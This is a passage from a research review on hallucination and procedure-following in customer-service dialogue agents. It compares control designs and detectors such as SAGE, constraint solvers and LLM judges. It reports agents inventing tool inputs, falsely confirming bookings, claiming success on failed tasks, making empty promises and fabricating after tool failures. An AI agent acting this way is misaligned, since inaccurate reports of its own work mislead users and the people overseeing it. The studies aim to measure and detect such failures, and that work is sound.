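An agent can also complete a task while skipping required steps. Two of the researchers worked out the required order of steps for 40 phone-company tasks and checked four runs of each task against it. PolicyGuide's agent succeeded in 142 of the 160 runs, but it both succeeded and followed every required step in only 90. The agent alone succeeded in 79 and followed every step in 28.

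### The graph and the tracker

PolicyGuide combines a graph with an outside tracker. Kang and colleagues removed each in turn to find out which matters. The table gives pass^4. Retail and the phone company have only 40 tasks each here, so their figures differ from those above.

| Version | Airline | Retail | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.460 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt, no tracker | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
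| Tracker with the policy text, no graph | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.350 |
| Tracker with the graph | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

With the graph only in its prompt, the retail agent completed 14 tasks every time, down from 23 with no graph. The whole decline was in tasks that required changing an order. Kang and colleagues conclude that access to a workflow does not ensure that an agent follows it reliably. The retail policy consists mostly of checks that can be done in any sequence, so the 104-node graph may have given the agent a lot to read and little new information.

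The tracker without the graph ran as often as the one with it and sent the agent the same kind of instructions, but it achieved much less, so the gains can't come only from having a second model reread the conversation. The test without the tracker is harder to interpret because it removed the stored record, the instructions at each turn and the block on unauthorized changes all at once, and any of the three could account for the difference.

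### Missing details and failed tools

Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Beyond IVR*, using a benchmark called JourneyBench. They work at Observe.AI, which runs one of the two designs in its clients' call centers, so they have an interest in the result.

One agent had the whole procedure and all the tools in a single prompt. The other saw only the current step and its tools, and code chose the next step based on the tool results. The test covered 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. A conversation scored zero if the agent omitted, added or misplaced a tool call. Otherwise, its score was the share of tool inputs that were correct.

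| Situation | GPT-4o, whole procedure | GPT-4o, one step at a time | GPT-4o-mini, whole procedure | GPT-4o-mini, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.326 | 0.816 |
| The user lacks a detail | 0.309 | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0.414 |

For both models, outside control made no difference when everything worked. It helped when a tool failed or the user lacked a necessary detail, which is also when an agent seems most likely to make something up. In one conversation, the user did not have a customer ID. The agent given the whole procedure replied "No problem at all!" and offered to move on to other tasks, while the agent working step by step said it could not verify the account without the ID.

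Balaji and colleagues found invented tool inputs in both designs, though they did not count them. In one example, a loan applicant gave a credit score of 720. The agent used 700, a sample value from the tool's description, and then told the applicant that a score of 700 was good. The agent working step by step was less prone to this, but its software chose the steps without checking where the values came from. Comparing the input with the user's message would have exposed the error.

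### A direct count of hallucinations

Ye (2025; not the Ye who led the SOP-Agent study) counted hallucinations directly in *Task Memory Engine*. The system stores a task as a graph of linked items, each with its current and past values. For each user message, a language model decides whether the user is adding something, changing something or asking a question. If a soup and dumplings both contain celery and the user replaces it with mushrooms, the system updates the shared ingredient, which changes both dishes.

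Ye compared this system with three others, all using GPT-4o, on four scripted conversations with 27 user turns in total. "Confusions" are misread requests.

| System | Hallucinations | Confusions |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 4 | 4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 1 |
| ReAct | 3 | 5 |
| Task Memory Engine | 0 | 0 |

In the travel script, the user said the trip would start in Chicago and later asked, "wasn't I departing from Boston?" ReAct changed the starting point to Boston, while Task Memory Engine treated the message as a question and kept Chicago.

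Task Memory Engine's zero hallucinations are weak evidence that it helps. On its first attempt, the system listed phone cases that the user had already removed from a shopping cart. Ye then changed how it stored that task, and the error disappeared. The sample is also tiny. If ReAct and Task Memory Engine were equally likely to hallucinate, all three errors would still fall to ReAct about 12% of the time.

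ReAct's three hallucinations were all failures to keep track of the conversation, such as leaving a participant out of a meeting, rather than invented tool results like TX41. When the user asked for a hotel near downtown, Task Memory Engine replied "Hotel near downtown set", which a stricter auditor would accept only if the log contained a hotel search. The study suggests that a structured record helps an agent remember what the user said, but it offers little evidence about false bookings.

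### Requests outside the flow

Users change their minds, skip ahead and ask unrelated questions. Critics of fixed flows argue that software can't anticipate all of this. *FlowAgent* tested this by adding three kinds of disruption to simulated conversations: changes to the request, jumps forward or back in the procedure, and answers that avoided the agent's question. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates and includes, for comparison, a ReAct agent whose prompt contained the flow as ordinary text.

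| Conversations based on | ReAct, ordinary | ReAct, disrupted | FlowAgent, ordinary | FlowAgent, disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' own data | 62.5% | 18.0% | 67.7% | 32.0% |
| STAR | 40.2% | 4.6% | 42.8% | 10.2% |
| Schema-Guided Dialogue | 34.6% | 3.3% | 32.8% | 7.2% |

FlowAgent's success rate fell by more than half on all three datasets, though the paper calls the decline "slight". Rigid software is probably not the main cause, because the success rate of the agent without any software controls fell even more. In a separate test with disruptions, removing FlowAgent's controls lowered its success rate on the developers' own data from 57.3% to 43.8%.

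Genie avoids some of the problem because its worksheets don't prescribe a path. Users can give values in any order, change them later or ask a question in the middle of a form. The step-by-step agent in JourneyBench also lets users correct an answer within the current step.

The step-by-step agent could still be unhelpful. In one conversation, the customer verification tool failed, and the user asked about a service outage downtown instead. The agent with the whole procedure looked for an outage and reported one, while the step-by-step agent said it had no tool for this. Its refusal followed the procedure, which required verification first, but a customer without service would probably have preferred the other answer. A tool result supported that answer, so in this case the restriction prevented a breach of procedure rather than a hallucination.

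### Writing the flow

Someone has to write the flow, and mistakes in it affect every conversation. If Air Canada's false refund rule had been part of a flow, the software would have applied it to every customer who asked.

Language models can now do much of the work of writing task flows, but people still need to check them. For JourneyBench, a model produced ten flows in under an hour. Balaji and colleagues estimate that this would take experts weeks. Five call-center workers then reviewed each flow for logic, coherence and suitable difficulty. Only four of the ten passed every check with all five reviewers.

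Worksheets can reduce the work of writing a flow by hand. The policy for the StarV2 banking task takes 9 lines in Genie and 31 in AnyTOD. But the developer also has to supply the tools and some examples for the parser, and real tasks are larger. The help-desk application needed seven task worksheets with 29 fields and 18 conditions, and Joshi and colleagues noticed a slight drop in performance as the number of worksheets grew.

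Kang and colleagues warn that a generated graph may copy errors from the policy or add restrictions that aren't in it. A correct graph also doesn't guarantee correct advice. In ten of PolicyGuide's 18 failed phone-company runs, the verifier told the agent to transfer the customer to a person, although the policy included a way to fix the problem. In the other eight, the agent said a transfer was necessary but never made the tool call.

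### Extra calls and delay

The cost depends on whether the software shortens the model's prompts or adds model calls. On the database test with GPT-3.5, StateFlow's short prompts cut the cost to $3.82, from $17.70 with ReAct. Genie makes two model calls per turn, one to read the message and one to write the reply, and costs about 25% more than the GPT-4 Turbo agent.

PolicyGuide adds 7 to 11 verifier calls to an average conversation, at a cost of $0.34 to $0.56, and makes conversations take about five and a half times as long. The average retail conversation went from 35 seconds to 194, including the time taken by the simulated customer. That delay might be acceptable in a text chat about a large refund, but hardly on the phone. Observe.AI's lighter design, in which code picks the next step from tool results, handles more than 6,000 phone calls a day.

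### Stronger models

If a model can follow a long procedure by itself, outside tracking may be unnecessary. Kang and colleagues' test with three models gives this argument some support. They used the airline graph that GPT 5.4 had written, and each model served as both agent and verifier. The scores are pass^4:

| Model | Agent alone | With PolicyGuard | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
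| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.480 | 0.600 | 0.680 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.780 |

The graph worked with models that had not written it. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did best of the three without help, completed only three more tasks out of 50 with it, and PolicyGuard's simpler check did just as well. The full tracker may not be worth the delay for a model at that level and a policy with few ordered steps.

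Kang and colleagues compared the three models only on the airline tasks. The phone company tasks would have been a better test, because the phone company's policy depends most on the order of steps. GPT 5.4 came out in March 2026, and newer models may need less help with the phone company's procedures too. JourneyBench suggests checking difficult conversations before removing the software, since GPT-4o seemed not to need it until a tool failed or a detail was missing.

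A stored record would be useful even if the model never lost track of the task. No model can determine whether a booking succeeded without a result from the booking system. If the software stores that result, it can also check the agent's statements to the user against the record.

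## How are invented values and actions detected when the agent has a task to complete?

In open conversation, evaluators can check a reply's claims against the web, but to check a booking they need the log of tool calls. They can also compare the reply with the dialogue state and the task flow. Older scores use little of this evidence because researchers designed them to measure whether a system understood the user and completed the task.

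### Scores for understanding and completion

*Know Your Mistakes* (2025) defines the two usual scores for a dialogue state. Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns in which the system's state exactly matches a reference state. Slot F1 combines precision and recall for individual slots.

After the user's first message in the train example, the reference state holds four values: Oxford, London, Friday and two passengers. Three different systems would score as follows on that turn:

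| What the system does | Joint goal accuracy | Slot precision | Slot recall | Slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records the four values, plus 09:15 and a railcard | 0% | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| Records only three of the four values | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| Records the four values, but invents a train and a booking in its reply | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Joint goal accuracy marks a turn as wrong whether the system invents a value or forgets one. *Know Your Mistakes* also uses the share of turns with at least one false positive slot, which comes closer to counting invented values. But all of these scores are based only on the dialogue state, so the third system gets a perfect score.

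These scores can also penalize a correct system. Khoury and colleagues object that they need a reference conversation and fail when a task has several legitimate outcomes. If the user in the reference conversation took the 09:02 and a live user chooses the 09:32, an accurate state counts as wrong.

Other scores cover the whole conversation. *Universal Post-Processing Networks for Joint Optimization of Modules in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2025) measures whether the system gave the user the requested information (inform precision and recall), whether the hotel or restaurant it offered met the user's conditions (match rate), and whether its booking met them (book rate). A conversation succeeds only if inform recall, match rate and book rate all reach 100% within 20 turns. As with the scores in PolicyGuide's tests, the system gets no credit for admitting failure and can succeed despite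 inventing a detail.

An agent can even be scored as successful when its answer is unsupported. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks whose essential tools were missing, and some still produced the correct output. In 91 of 100 such cases checked by hand, the agent had answered without calling any of the required tools. The tasks came from public datasets, so the models may have memorized the answers.

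In *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains*, Pan, Cadamuro and Groh show how much can be missed by scoring only the dialogue state. They had ChatGPT perform four steps of a traditional dialogue system on 500 samples from MultiWOZ. Three people labeled each output, and the majority decided whether it contained a hallucination. The researchers then tested how well GPT-4 and their own small detector identified the hallucinations. The last column gives the accuracy of a detector that never flags anything, calculated from the hallucination rates.

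| Step | Hallucinated | GPT-4's accuracy | Trained detector's accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the subject | 6.0% | 85.2% | 95.9% | 94.0% |
| Recording the state | 17.0% | 81.9% | 82.7% | 83.0% |
| Choosing an action | 28.8% | 70.7% | 70.1% | 71.2% |
| Writing the reply | 17.6% | 77.1% | 81.4% | 82.4% |

The model hallucinated most when choosing an action. In one case, the database had found no suitable restaurant and the model chose to recommend one anyway. Newer models would presumably do better. Only one of the detectors' eight results was better than flagging nothing. Reading an output and guessing whether it looks wrong is unreliable, at least for models of that generation.

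### Comparing the state before and after a turn

Khoury and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed SAGE to check each turn against the task flow instead of a reference conversation. SAGE starts by listing every slot whose value changed during the turn, with its old and new values. If *s*ₜ₋₁ is the state before turn *t* and *s*ₜ the state after it, this "state diff" is

Δₜ = {(x, sₜ₋₁[x], sₜ[x]) : sₜ₋₁[x] ≠ sₜ[x]}

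SAGE then looks for four kinds of failure:

- **Ignored user value:** the user supplied a value, but the state does not record it.
- **Wrong next field:** the agent asks for a slot that the flow does not allow at that point.
- **Premature confirmation:** the agent confirms the task although the conditions for completing it were not met before the turn.
- **Unsupported value:** the state gains a value that the conversation does not support.

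Premature confirmations and unsupported values are inventions. An ignored value is an omission, but it can lead to an invention later because the agent still has to fill the slot.

The check runs in stages:

1. A program turns the flow and the state diff into separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the conversation supports 09:15 as the departure time.
2. Fixed rules answer the questions that depend only on the flow and the state, such as whether a required slot was empty.
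3. An entailment model answers most of the questions about wording. This is a small language model that estimates whether one text follows from another. SAGE subtracts the probability that the conversation contradicts a claim from the probability that it supports the claim. If the result lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the model abstains.
4. A large language model can answer some of the questions that remain. This stage is optional.

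A turn fails if any answer reveals a failure, and passes if every question has an answer and no answer reveals a failure. Otherwise the turn is undecided, and undecided turns count as passes in the published scores.

The outcome for the train reply depends on whether the agent also wrote its inventions into the dialogue state:

| Check | Inventions in the reply and the state | Inventions only in the reply |
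|---|---|---|
| Ignored user value | No failure: the state has all four of the user's values | No failure |
| Wrong next field | No failure: the agent asked for nothing | No failure |
| Premature confirmation | Failure: required slots were empty | Failure |
| Unsupported value | Failure: 09:15, the railcard and TX41 | No failure: the state gained only the user's values |

In both versions, SAGE detects the error because the agent says "You're booked". If the agent had written only "There's a 09:15 on Friday" and left the time slot empty, SAGE would not have flagged the turn. Khoury and colleagues report this gap in one of their tests, where SAGE missed five of 103 failures in which the agent stated a value that the state did not record.

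The entailment stage may also have a weakness. Suppose the model assigns a 3% probability that the user's request supports 09:15, 10% that it contradicts 09:15, and 87% that it does neither. Support minus contradiction is −7%, so the model abstains and the invented time passes. Scores like these are natural for a detail the user never mentioned. The definition of an unsupported value also doesn't exclude the agent's own earlier replies as support, so a time invented in one turn might count as supported in the next.

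### SAGE and LLM judges

Khoury and colleagues took real turns from three collections of conversations and inserted failures into about half of them. The collections were MultiWOZ, Schema-Guided Dialogue, and ABCD, a set of customer-service conversations. They compared SAGE with three kinds of judge based on GPT-4.1. One combined six ratings of the same turn, one gave a single verdict, and in the third, GPT-4.1-mini decided the easy cases and passed the others to GPT-4.1. Each cell gives precision / recall / F1 in percent:

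| Evaluator | MultiWOZ, all four failures (250 turns) | MultiWOZ, unsupported values (250) | Schema-Guided, all four failures (280) | ABCD, unsupported values (223) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE without a large model | 88.4 / 84.9 / 86.6 | 89.1 / 95.0 / 92.0 | 88.8 / 84.1 / 86.4 | 90.7 / 95.1 / 92.9 |
| SAGE with a large model | 79.7 / 87.3 / 83.3 | 79.6 / 96.7 / 87.3 | 85.3 / 84.8 / 85.0 | 82.5 / 96.1 / 88.8 |
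| Six ratings | 96.5 / 65.1 / 77.7 | 95.6 / 89.3 / 92.3 | 96.2 / 66.2 / 78.4 | 82.3 / 76.7 / 79.4 |
| Single verdict | 69.4 / 93.7 / 79.7 | – | – | 82.1 / 93.2 / 87.3 |
| Small model, then large | 59.0 / 99.2 / 74.0 | 61.7 / 100 / 76.3 | 69.3 / 91.4 / 78.9 | 49.3 / 100 / 66.0 |

The six-rating judge was usually right when it flagged a turn, but it missed about a third of the failures in the two mixed sets. The two-model judge caught nearly all the failures but also flagged many sound turns. SAGE was more balanced between missed failures and false flags. Without the large model, it took 0.03 seconds per turn on a laptop, while the six-rating judge took 12 seconds and cost about $5 to $8 per thousand turns.

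SAGE's advantage in accuracy is less certain. Only its lead on the Schema-Guided set remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On that set, the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini scored 85.9% when given the dialogue state, practically the same as SAGE. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so current judges may do better than all of them.

Showing a judge more evidence can make it miss more unsupported values. On the MultiWOZ turns with such values, the six-rating judge's recall fell from 89.3% to 72.7% when it was shown the state before and after the turn. Khoury and colleagues suggest that the judge then focused on whether the state was consistent instead of whether the conversation supported the reply.

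### Failures made to be found

The main weakness of this comparison is that the researchers created the failures themselves. They made premature confirmations by replacing the agent's reply with a sentence like "Booking confirmed" while a required slot was empty, and SAGE's rule for premature confirmations checks for exactly that combination. The rules for ignored values and wrong next fields match the inserted failures in the same way. The test for unsupported values is more independent because it relies mostly on a publicly available entailment model, but the researchers chose invented values that such a model could detect.

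To find out whether people would consider these turns faulty, two annotators labeled 200 of them without knowing which had been altered. They agreed with each other on 97%. The table shows how often their shared verdict matched the intended one for altered turns in the two mixed sets:

| Inserted failure | Turns | Annotators also saw a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Premature confirmation | 14 | 100% |
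| Unsupported value | 39 | 95% |
| Wrong next field | 15 | 73% |
| Ignored user value | 30 | 3% (one turn) |

The annotators could see the state before and after each turn, so they could have noticed a missing value. They may not have compared the two records slot by slot, or may not have counted an omission as a failure, perhaps because the agent could still ask again. The high agreement on the first two rows matters more for detecting inventions.

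The best LLM judge agreed with the annotators more closely than SAGE did, with an F1 of 90.4% compared with 82.5%. Without the ignored values, the scores were 92.0% and 90.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. SAGE is therefore about as good as that judge at finding the failures people recognize, and it is much cheaper.

SAGE also depends on the flow being right. In the version with a large model, switching off the fixed rules raised F1 from 87.0% to 91.1% on MultiWOZ's unsupported values, because the rules had flagged questions that the agent was allowed to ask. Paraphrasing the slot names and descriptions in the Schema-Guided set lowered SAGE's F1 from 86.4% to 62.8%. The judges' scores also fell, but a developer who renames a slot is unlikely to expect the detector to get worse.

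### A conversation as a set of constraints

SAGE checks one turn at a time. Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026), in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, check a whole conversation at once by treating it as a constraint satisfaction problem, which is a puzzle like a sudoku, with blanks to fill and rules that the entries must obey. ("TODs" are task-oriented dialogues.)

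The blanks are the places in the conversation that mention a slot value or a number of search results. There are six rules:

1. A value must fit its slot, so a type of food can't stand where an area belongs.
2. Mentions of the same value must stay the same throughout the conversation.
3. Alternatives listed in one sentence must differ from one another.
4. If the agent says that nothing matches, the database must contain no match.
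5. If it says that something matches, the database must contain at least one match.
6. If it gives a number of matches, the number must be right.

In the paper's example, the database has two Spanish restaurants and a Lebanese one called Beirut. When the user asks for Spanish food, the agent says there are three Spanish restaurants and later suggests Beirut. A program called a solver finds every way of filling the blanks that obeys the rules, then picks the one closest to the actual conversation. Three changes would repair the conversation: "three" to "two", "Lebanese" to "Spanish", and "Beirut" to "Taberna", the cheap Spanish restaurant. The sentence about Beirut is true on its own, so checking only that turn against the database would find no error.

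Labruna and colleagues tested this on 108 conversations from MultiWOZ, half of which they had made inconsistent by changing values at random:

| How the system found the blanks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human annotations, whole conversation | 91.6% |
| Human annotations, each turn separately | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 75.9% |
| Guessing | 50.0% |

The solver makes no mistakes in applying the rules, so the fall from 91.6% to 75.9% comes from GPT-4o's errors in finding the values. The fall amounts to about 17 more wrong verdicts out of 108. The 91.6% is probably too high, because the researchers used the solver to help remove faulty conversations from the consistent half and made the other half by breaking the rules that the solver checks.

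They also gave language models 950 conversations with the values removed and asked them to fill in the blanks from a database. GPT-4o produced a fully consistent conversation 14% of the time. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction* (Labruna and Magnini, 2024), found 15% for GPT-3.5 on 131 restaurant conversations. These figures don't measure how often agents invent values, because the models also had to guess what the user had said, and one wrong value out of about ten made a conversation count as inconsistent.

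For the train booking, the rules could catch "there are three trains" when the search had returned two, but they could not check "You're booked", because the database lists trains, not the agent's actions.

### Claims about actions

An evaluator checks a reported action by recognizing the claim in the reply and looking for a matching entry in the log. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) include this test in a benchmark built at Dialpad, a business communications company. The judge must flag a conversation if the agent claims a real-world action, such as "I've booked" or "I've cancelled", "without a corresponding successful tool call earlier in the conversation".

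The instructions include two exceptions. Announcing a transfer to a colleague doesn't count as an invented action unless the agent has a tool for transfers, and a tool call that visibly fails counts as a tool-use error instead. The second exception could mislead a judge. If the train agent called the booking tool, received an error and then wrote "You're booked", the call would be a tool-use error, but the sentence would still be an invention.

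*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to promises. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty if the agent cannot run again before the user's next message. Whether the agent could keep such a promise depends only on its tools and settings, so an evaluator can check this without waiting to see if the reminder arrives. By this standard, a train agent that promises to text the platform number without a texting tool has made an empty commitment. If it has the tool but doesn't schedule the text, it could keep the promise but has done nothing to ensure that it will.

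In their checker, a language model extracts the promises without seeing the agent's tools, and code decides in most cases whether the tools could fulfill them. Another prompt has a language model check whether the reply reports an action that no tool call performed. The verdicts agreed fairly well with 400 human labels, and most of the checker's errors were false alarms. But the code checks only that the agent called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

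With no tools and no information about their own limits, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters made a false claim or an empty promise in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it also judged the replies. All 293 requests invited such promises, and about half came from templates that the researchers wrote. The researchers had found almost no requests of this kind in public chat logs, so the rates are little evidence of how often models do this in everyday use.

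When a tool fails, an evaluator faces a different problem, because the log contains a call but no usable result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut this rate roughly tenfold. The sentence also had the agent leave a fixed marker in its output, so simple text-matching software can detect the failures that the agent reports.

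### Judges who believe the agent

A judge that has the whole log can still accept a false claim. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 published runs on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark used to test PolicyGuide. The agent claimed success at the end of 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, which is 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in the phone-company tasks, where the simulated customer can check the phone.

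Advani identified these cases by combining the benchmark's verdict with a search for phrases such as "has been" and "all set". Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the 200 labels they checked. Some of these agents may have carried out a real action that was wrong or incomplete, so the 616 cases may not all be inventions like "You're booked".

Five LLM judges, using several prompts, then tried to distinguish false successes from real ones. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random false success a higher suspicion score than a random real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. No judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the correct outcome in its prompt. Judges were more likely to classify a task as finished if the agent used confident language. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data.

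The classifier is useful for choosing which conversations a person should read, but it recognizes the typical wording of false successes and doesn't check whether the action took place. An operator with access to the booking database can look up the booking instead. The judges also had to answer a broad question, whether the task was complete. Advani's results don't show how well judges would answer the narrower question of whether the log contains a successful booking call.

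### Seventeen models and five judges

Laskar and colleagues scored 17 models in 500 simulated customer-service conversations each. Fixed rules checked that the agent had called every required tool, had recovered from any call to a tool it didn't have, and had brought the conversation to an end. Five LLM judges also rated each conversation. To pass, it had to satisfy the rules, reach an appropriate outcome, follow the procedure and company restrictions closely, and contain no invented action. These are the results for six of the models:

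| Model | Passed the rules | Passed, average of five judges | Strictest to most lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 45.0% | 33.8% to 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 35.9% | 25.0% to 50.6% |
| GPT-5 | 78.0% | 25.0% | 13.0% to 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 21.6% | 14.6% to 31.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 86.8% | 10.8% | 6.6% to 17.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.0% | 2.5% | 1.2% to 4.0% |

Ministral-8B passed the rules more often than GPT-5 but satisfied the judges less than half as often. The rules would have caught the train agent's original reply, because the agent never called the booking tool. They would have missed a false confirmation after a failed booking call, because they check only that the agent made the call.

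The gap between the columns may include conversations that failed because the agent skipped a step or broke a company rule, so it does not measure the rate of invented actions. Laskar and colleagues had each judge record whether the agent had invented an action but did not publish those results separately, so their benchmark defines invented actions well without showing how common they are.

The choice of scenarios also affects the results. The researchers generated 1,800 scenarios, had GPT-5.5 play the agent in them, and kept 500 in which it succeeded. This ensures the tasks are possible, but it probably removes some situations in which even a strong model would invent something. It may also favor models similar to GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.4 came first with all five judges, three of which were not OpenAI models.

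### Agreement between judges

On average, two judges gave the same pass or fail verdict 84.2% of the time. This sounds high, but most conversations failed, so two judges who failed nearly everything would agree often without looking at the same problems. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. Suppose two judges each pass 20 of 100 conversations. If they chose at random, both would pass about 4 and both would fail about 64, so they would agree on 68. If they actually agree on 84, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They have achieved half of the possible improvement over chance.

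The average kappa between pairs of Dialpad judges was 0.524, usually described as moderate agreement. It ranged from 0.412 for GPT-5 and Qwen3.6-27B to 0.647 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The judges ranked the models in similar order, so much of the disagreement was about how strict to be. A developer can therefore compare two agents scored by the same judge, but a 45% from one judge isn't comparable with a 40% from another. These kappas are for the overall verdict, and the judges might agree more or less about invented actions alone. There were also no human verdicts to compare with, so the agreement doesn't show that the judges were right.

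*ToolTurns* compared its judge with people and found a kappa of 0.68 for whether the agent had met a request. Its fixed rule, called a hard-fail gate, fails a request if the tools returned only placeholder text describing what they would do, with no data. The gate decided 20 of 70,740 requests, or 0.03%, and the judge decided the rest. In SAGE, fixed rules settled 56% to 65% of the questions. SAGE's rules can use a flow and a dialogue state, whereas *ToolTurns* covers more than 11,000 tool functions and prescribes no procedure for any of them.

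The gate can miss invented values. In one conversation, a simulated user asked when the Los Angeles Lakers would next play at home. The tools returned errors, old games and some opponents' names, but no dates. The agent, GPT-OSS, gave exact dates for three home games and cited NBA.com. The gate let this answer through because the tools had returned some data, but the judge recognized that the dates had no source. By then the simulated user had accepted them and asked when the first game started.

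The same judge also wrongly labeled correct figures as fabricated. An agent had accurately reported the contents of a user's cryptocurrency wallet and repeated the figures in answer to the next question, but the judge could see only the tool results for the current question. In its explanations, the judge reported unsupported content in 7.3% of failed opening requests and 16.5% of failed follow-ups. Some of that increase may be due to the judge not seeing earlier tool results.

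A judge of task success can also let unsupported content through. When a phone database returned unusable records, Claude Opus 4.8 told the user so and described the Galaxy S23 from its own knowledge. The judge passed the answer because it met the user's need. In the Lakers problem, the same model gave a date it had found but said it couldn't confirm the time. The judge gave this answer the same failing verdict it had given GPT-OSS for inventing three dates.

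### Rules for records, judges for language

Rules work well when both things they compare are already structured, but they are harder to apply to a conversation because one of the two is a sentence.

| Invention | What a rule can do | What needs a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference TX41 | Search the tool results for the same text | Almost nothing, if references have a fixed format |
| The 09:15 train | Compare the time with the search results | Telling a departure time from an arrival time |
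| "You're booked" | Look for a successful booking call | Recognizing the many ways to say this |
| The railcard discount | Check that a tool priced a fare with a railcard | Deciding whether the user mentioned having one |
| A promise to text the platform number | Check the list of tools | Telling a promise from a suggestion |
| A price per passenger given as the total | Little, since the number is in the tool results | Working out what the number refers to |
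| A café on board | Nothing, unless the data has a field for catering | Noticing the claim and finding no source for it |

For the first five, a language model can extract a list of values and claimed actions from the reply, and code can compare that list with the log. Tang and colleagues' checker works roughly this way. The method's accuracy depends on the extraction, the step where Labruna and colleagues' system lost most of its accuracy. Reply templates avoid that step for the most important sentences.

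The last two need a judge that can see all the tool results, including those from earlier turns. Even a focused question doesn't guarantee a good answer, since adding a large language model to SAGE produced false alarms that outweighed its benefit. A sensible operator would let code block a false booking confirmation before it reached the user, but would have a person check anything the judge flags about the café before relying on it.

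## Can a conversation be wrong when every sentence in it is plausible?

Suppose the train agent responds to every request by asking for feedback on the website. The user would never get a ticket, but a detector for unsupported claims would flag nothing, because the agent hasn't made anything up.

Burdisso and colleagues call this failure procedural hallucination. The agent departs from the prescribed steps or goal of a conversation, even though each sentence is fluent and plausible. Their benchmark, DialFork (October 2026), covers four types. In the examples below, the user has just asked for a train from Oxford to London on Friday for two people, and the agent should search for one.

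| Type | What goes wrong | What the train agent might say |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong task flow | The agent follows the steps of a different task | "Which station's live departures would you like to see?" |
| Corrupted choice of steps | The agent repeats, skips or reorders steps | "And which day would you like to travel?" |
| Replaced goal | The agent pursues something other than the booking | "How would you rate our website so far?" |
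| Conflicting constraint | The agent keeps its goal but follows an extra rule that gets in the way, such as confirming everything | "Just to check, you're leaving from Oxford?" |

### Forking a correct conversation

To create such failures, Burdisso and colleagues needed tasks with a known correct procedure. They took these from *STAR* (2020), a collection of 5,820 conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel or reporting bank fraud. In STAR, one person played the user and another played the system, using a flowchart and a suggested reply for each step. DialFork reuses the flowcharts and the two players' instructions, but not the conversations.

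It creates new conversations as follows:

1. Two copies of the language model Gemma 4 31B talk to each other, one as the agent and one as the user. The agent follows the flow for its task.
2. Software picks four evenly spaced agent turns as fork points. If the agent has *T* turns, fork *k* comes at turn 1 + round((*k* − 1) × *T* ÷ 4). With eight turns, the forks come at turns 1, 3, 5 and 7.
3. The software runs the conversation again with the same random seed, so the opening repeats almost word for word. Just before the chosen turn, it gives the agent a new instruction, such as to skip required steps.
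4. The agent follows that instruction until the conversation ends.

The researchers kept 2,134 correct conversations. Each has 16 faulty versions (four types of fault at four points), so DialFork contains 36,278 conversations, covering 24 tasks.

Thirty volunteers checked 428 of the conversations, from five tasks. They first rated how well the agent followed its flow, without knowing whether the researchers had altered the conversation. Correct conversations averaged 94 out of 100. Conversations with one of the first three types of fault averaged 14 when the fault began at the first fork, and 19, 41 and 58 when it began at successively later forks. Some of this rise is expected, because a later fault leaves more correct turns before it. Conversations with a conflicting constraint scored higher, at 59 for the first fork and 70 for the last, probably because the agent still followed the required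 steps.

The researchers then told the volunteers the agent's new instruction and asked whether the agent had carried it out. The volunteers said it had, at least partly, in 91% of cases. As a check, the researchers sometimes described an instruction they had not used. The volunteers wrongly accepted it in 8% of correct conversations but in 45% of faulty ones, so they were better at recognizing that something was wrong than at identifying the fault. They identified the exact turn where the fault began in 67% of cases, and were within one agent turn of it in 77%.

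### Comparing how conversations unfold

DialFork sets three tasks for automatic methods: comparing two sets of conversations, comparing two individual conversations, and finding the turn where a conversation first goes wrong.

Burdisso and colleagues propose FlowKL, a measure for comparing sets of conversations, which a company might use to check whether a new agent behaves like the old one. FlowKL groups similar turns from correct conversations into steps and counts how often each step follows another. It then scores every conversation by how likely its sequence of steps is, and measures how much the two sets' scores differ. FlowKL was about as good as two existing measures at ranking sets of faulty conversations by how early the fault began. It scored highest of the three on corrupted steps, the type of fault in which order matters most.

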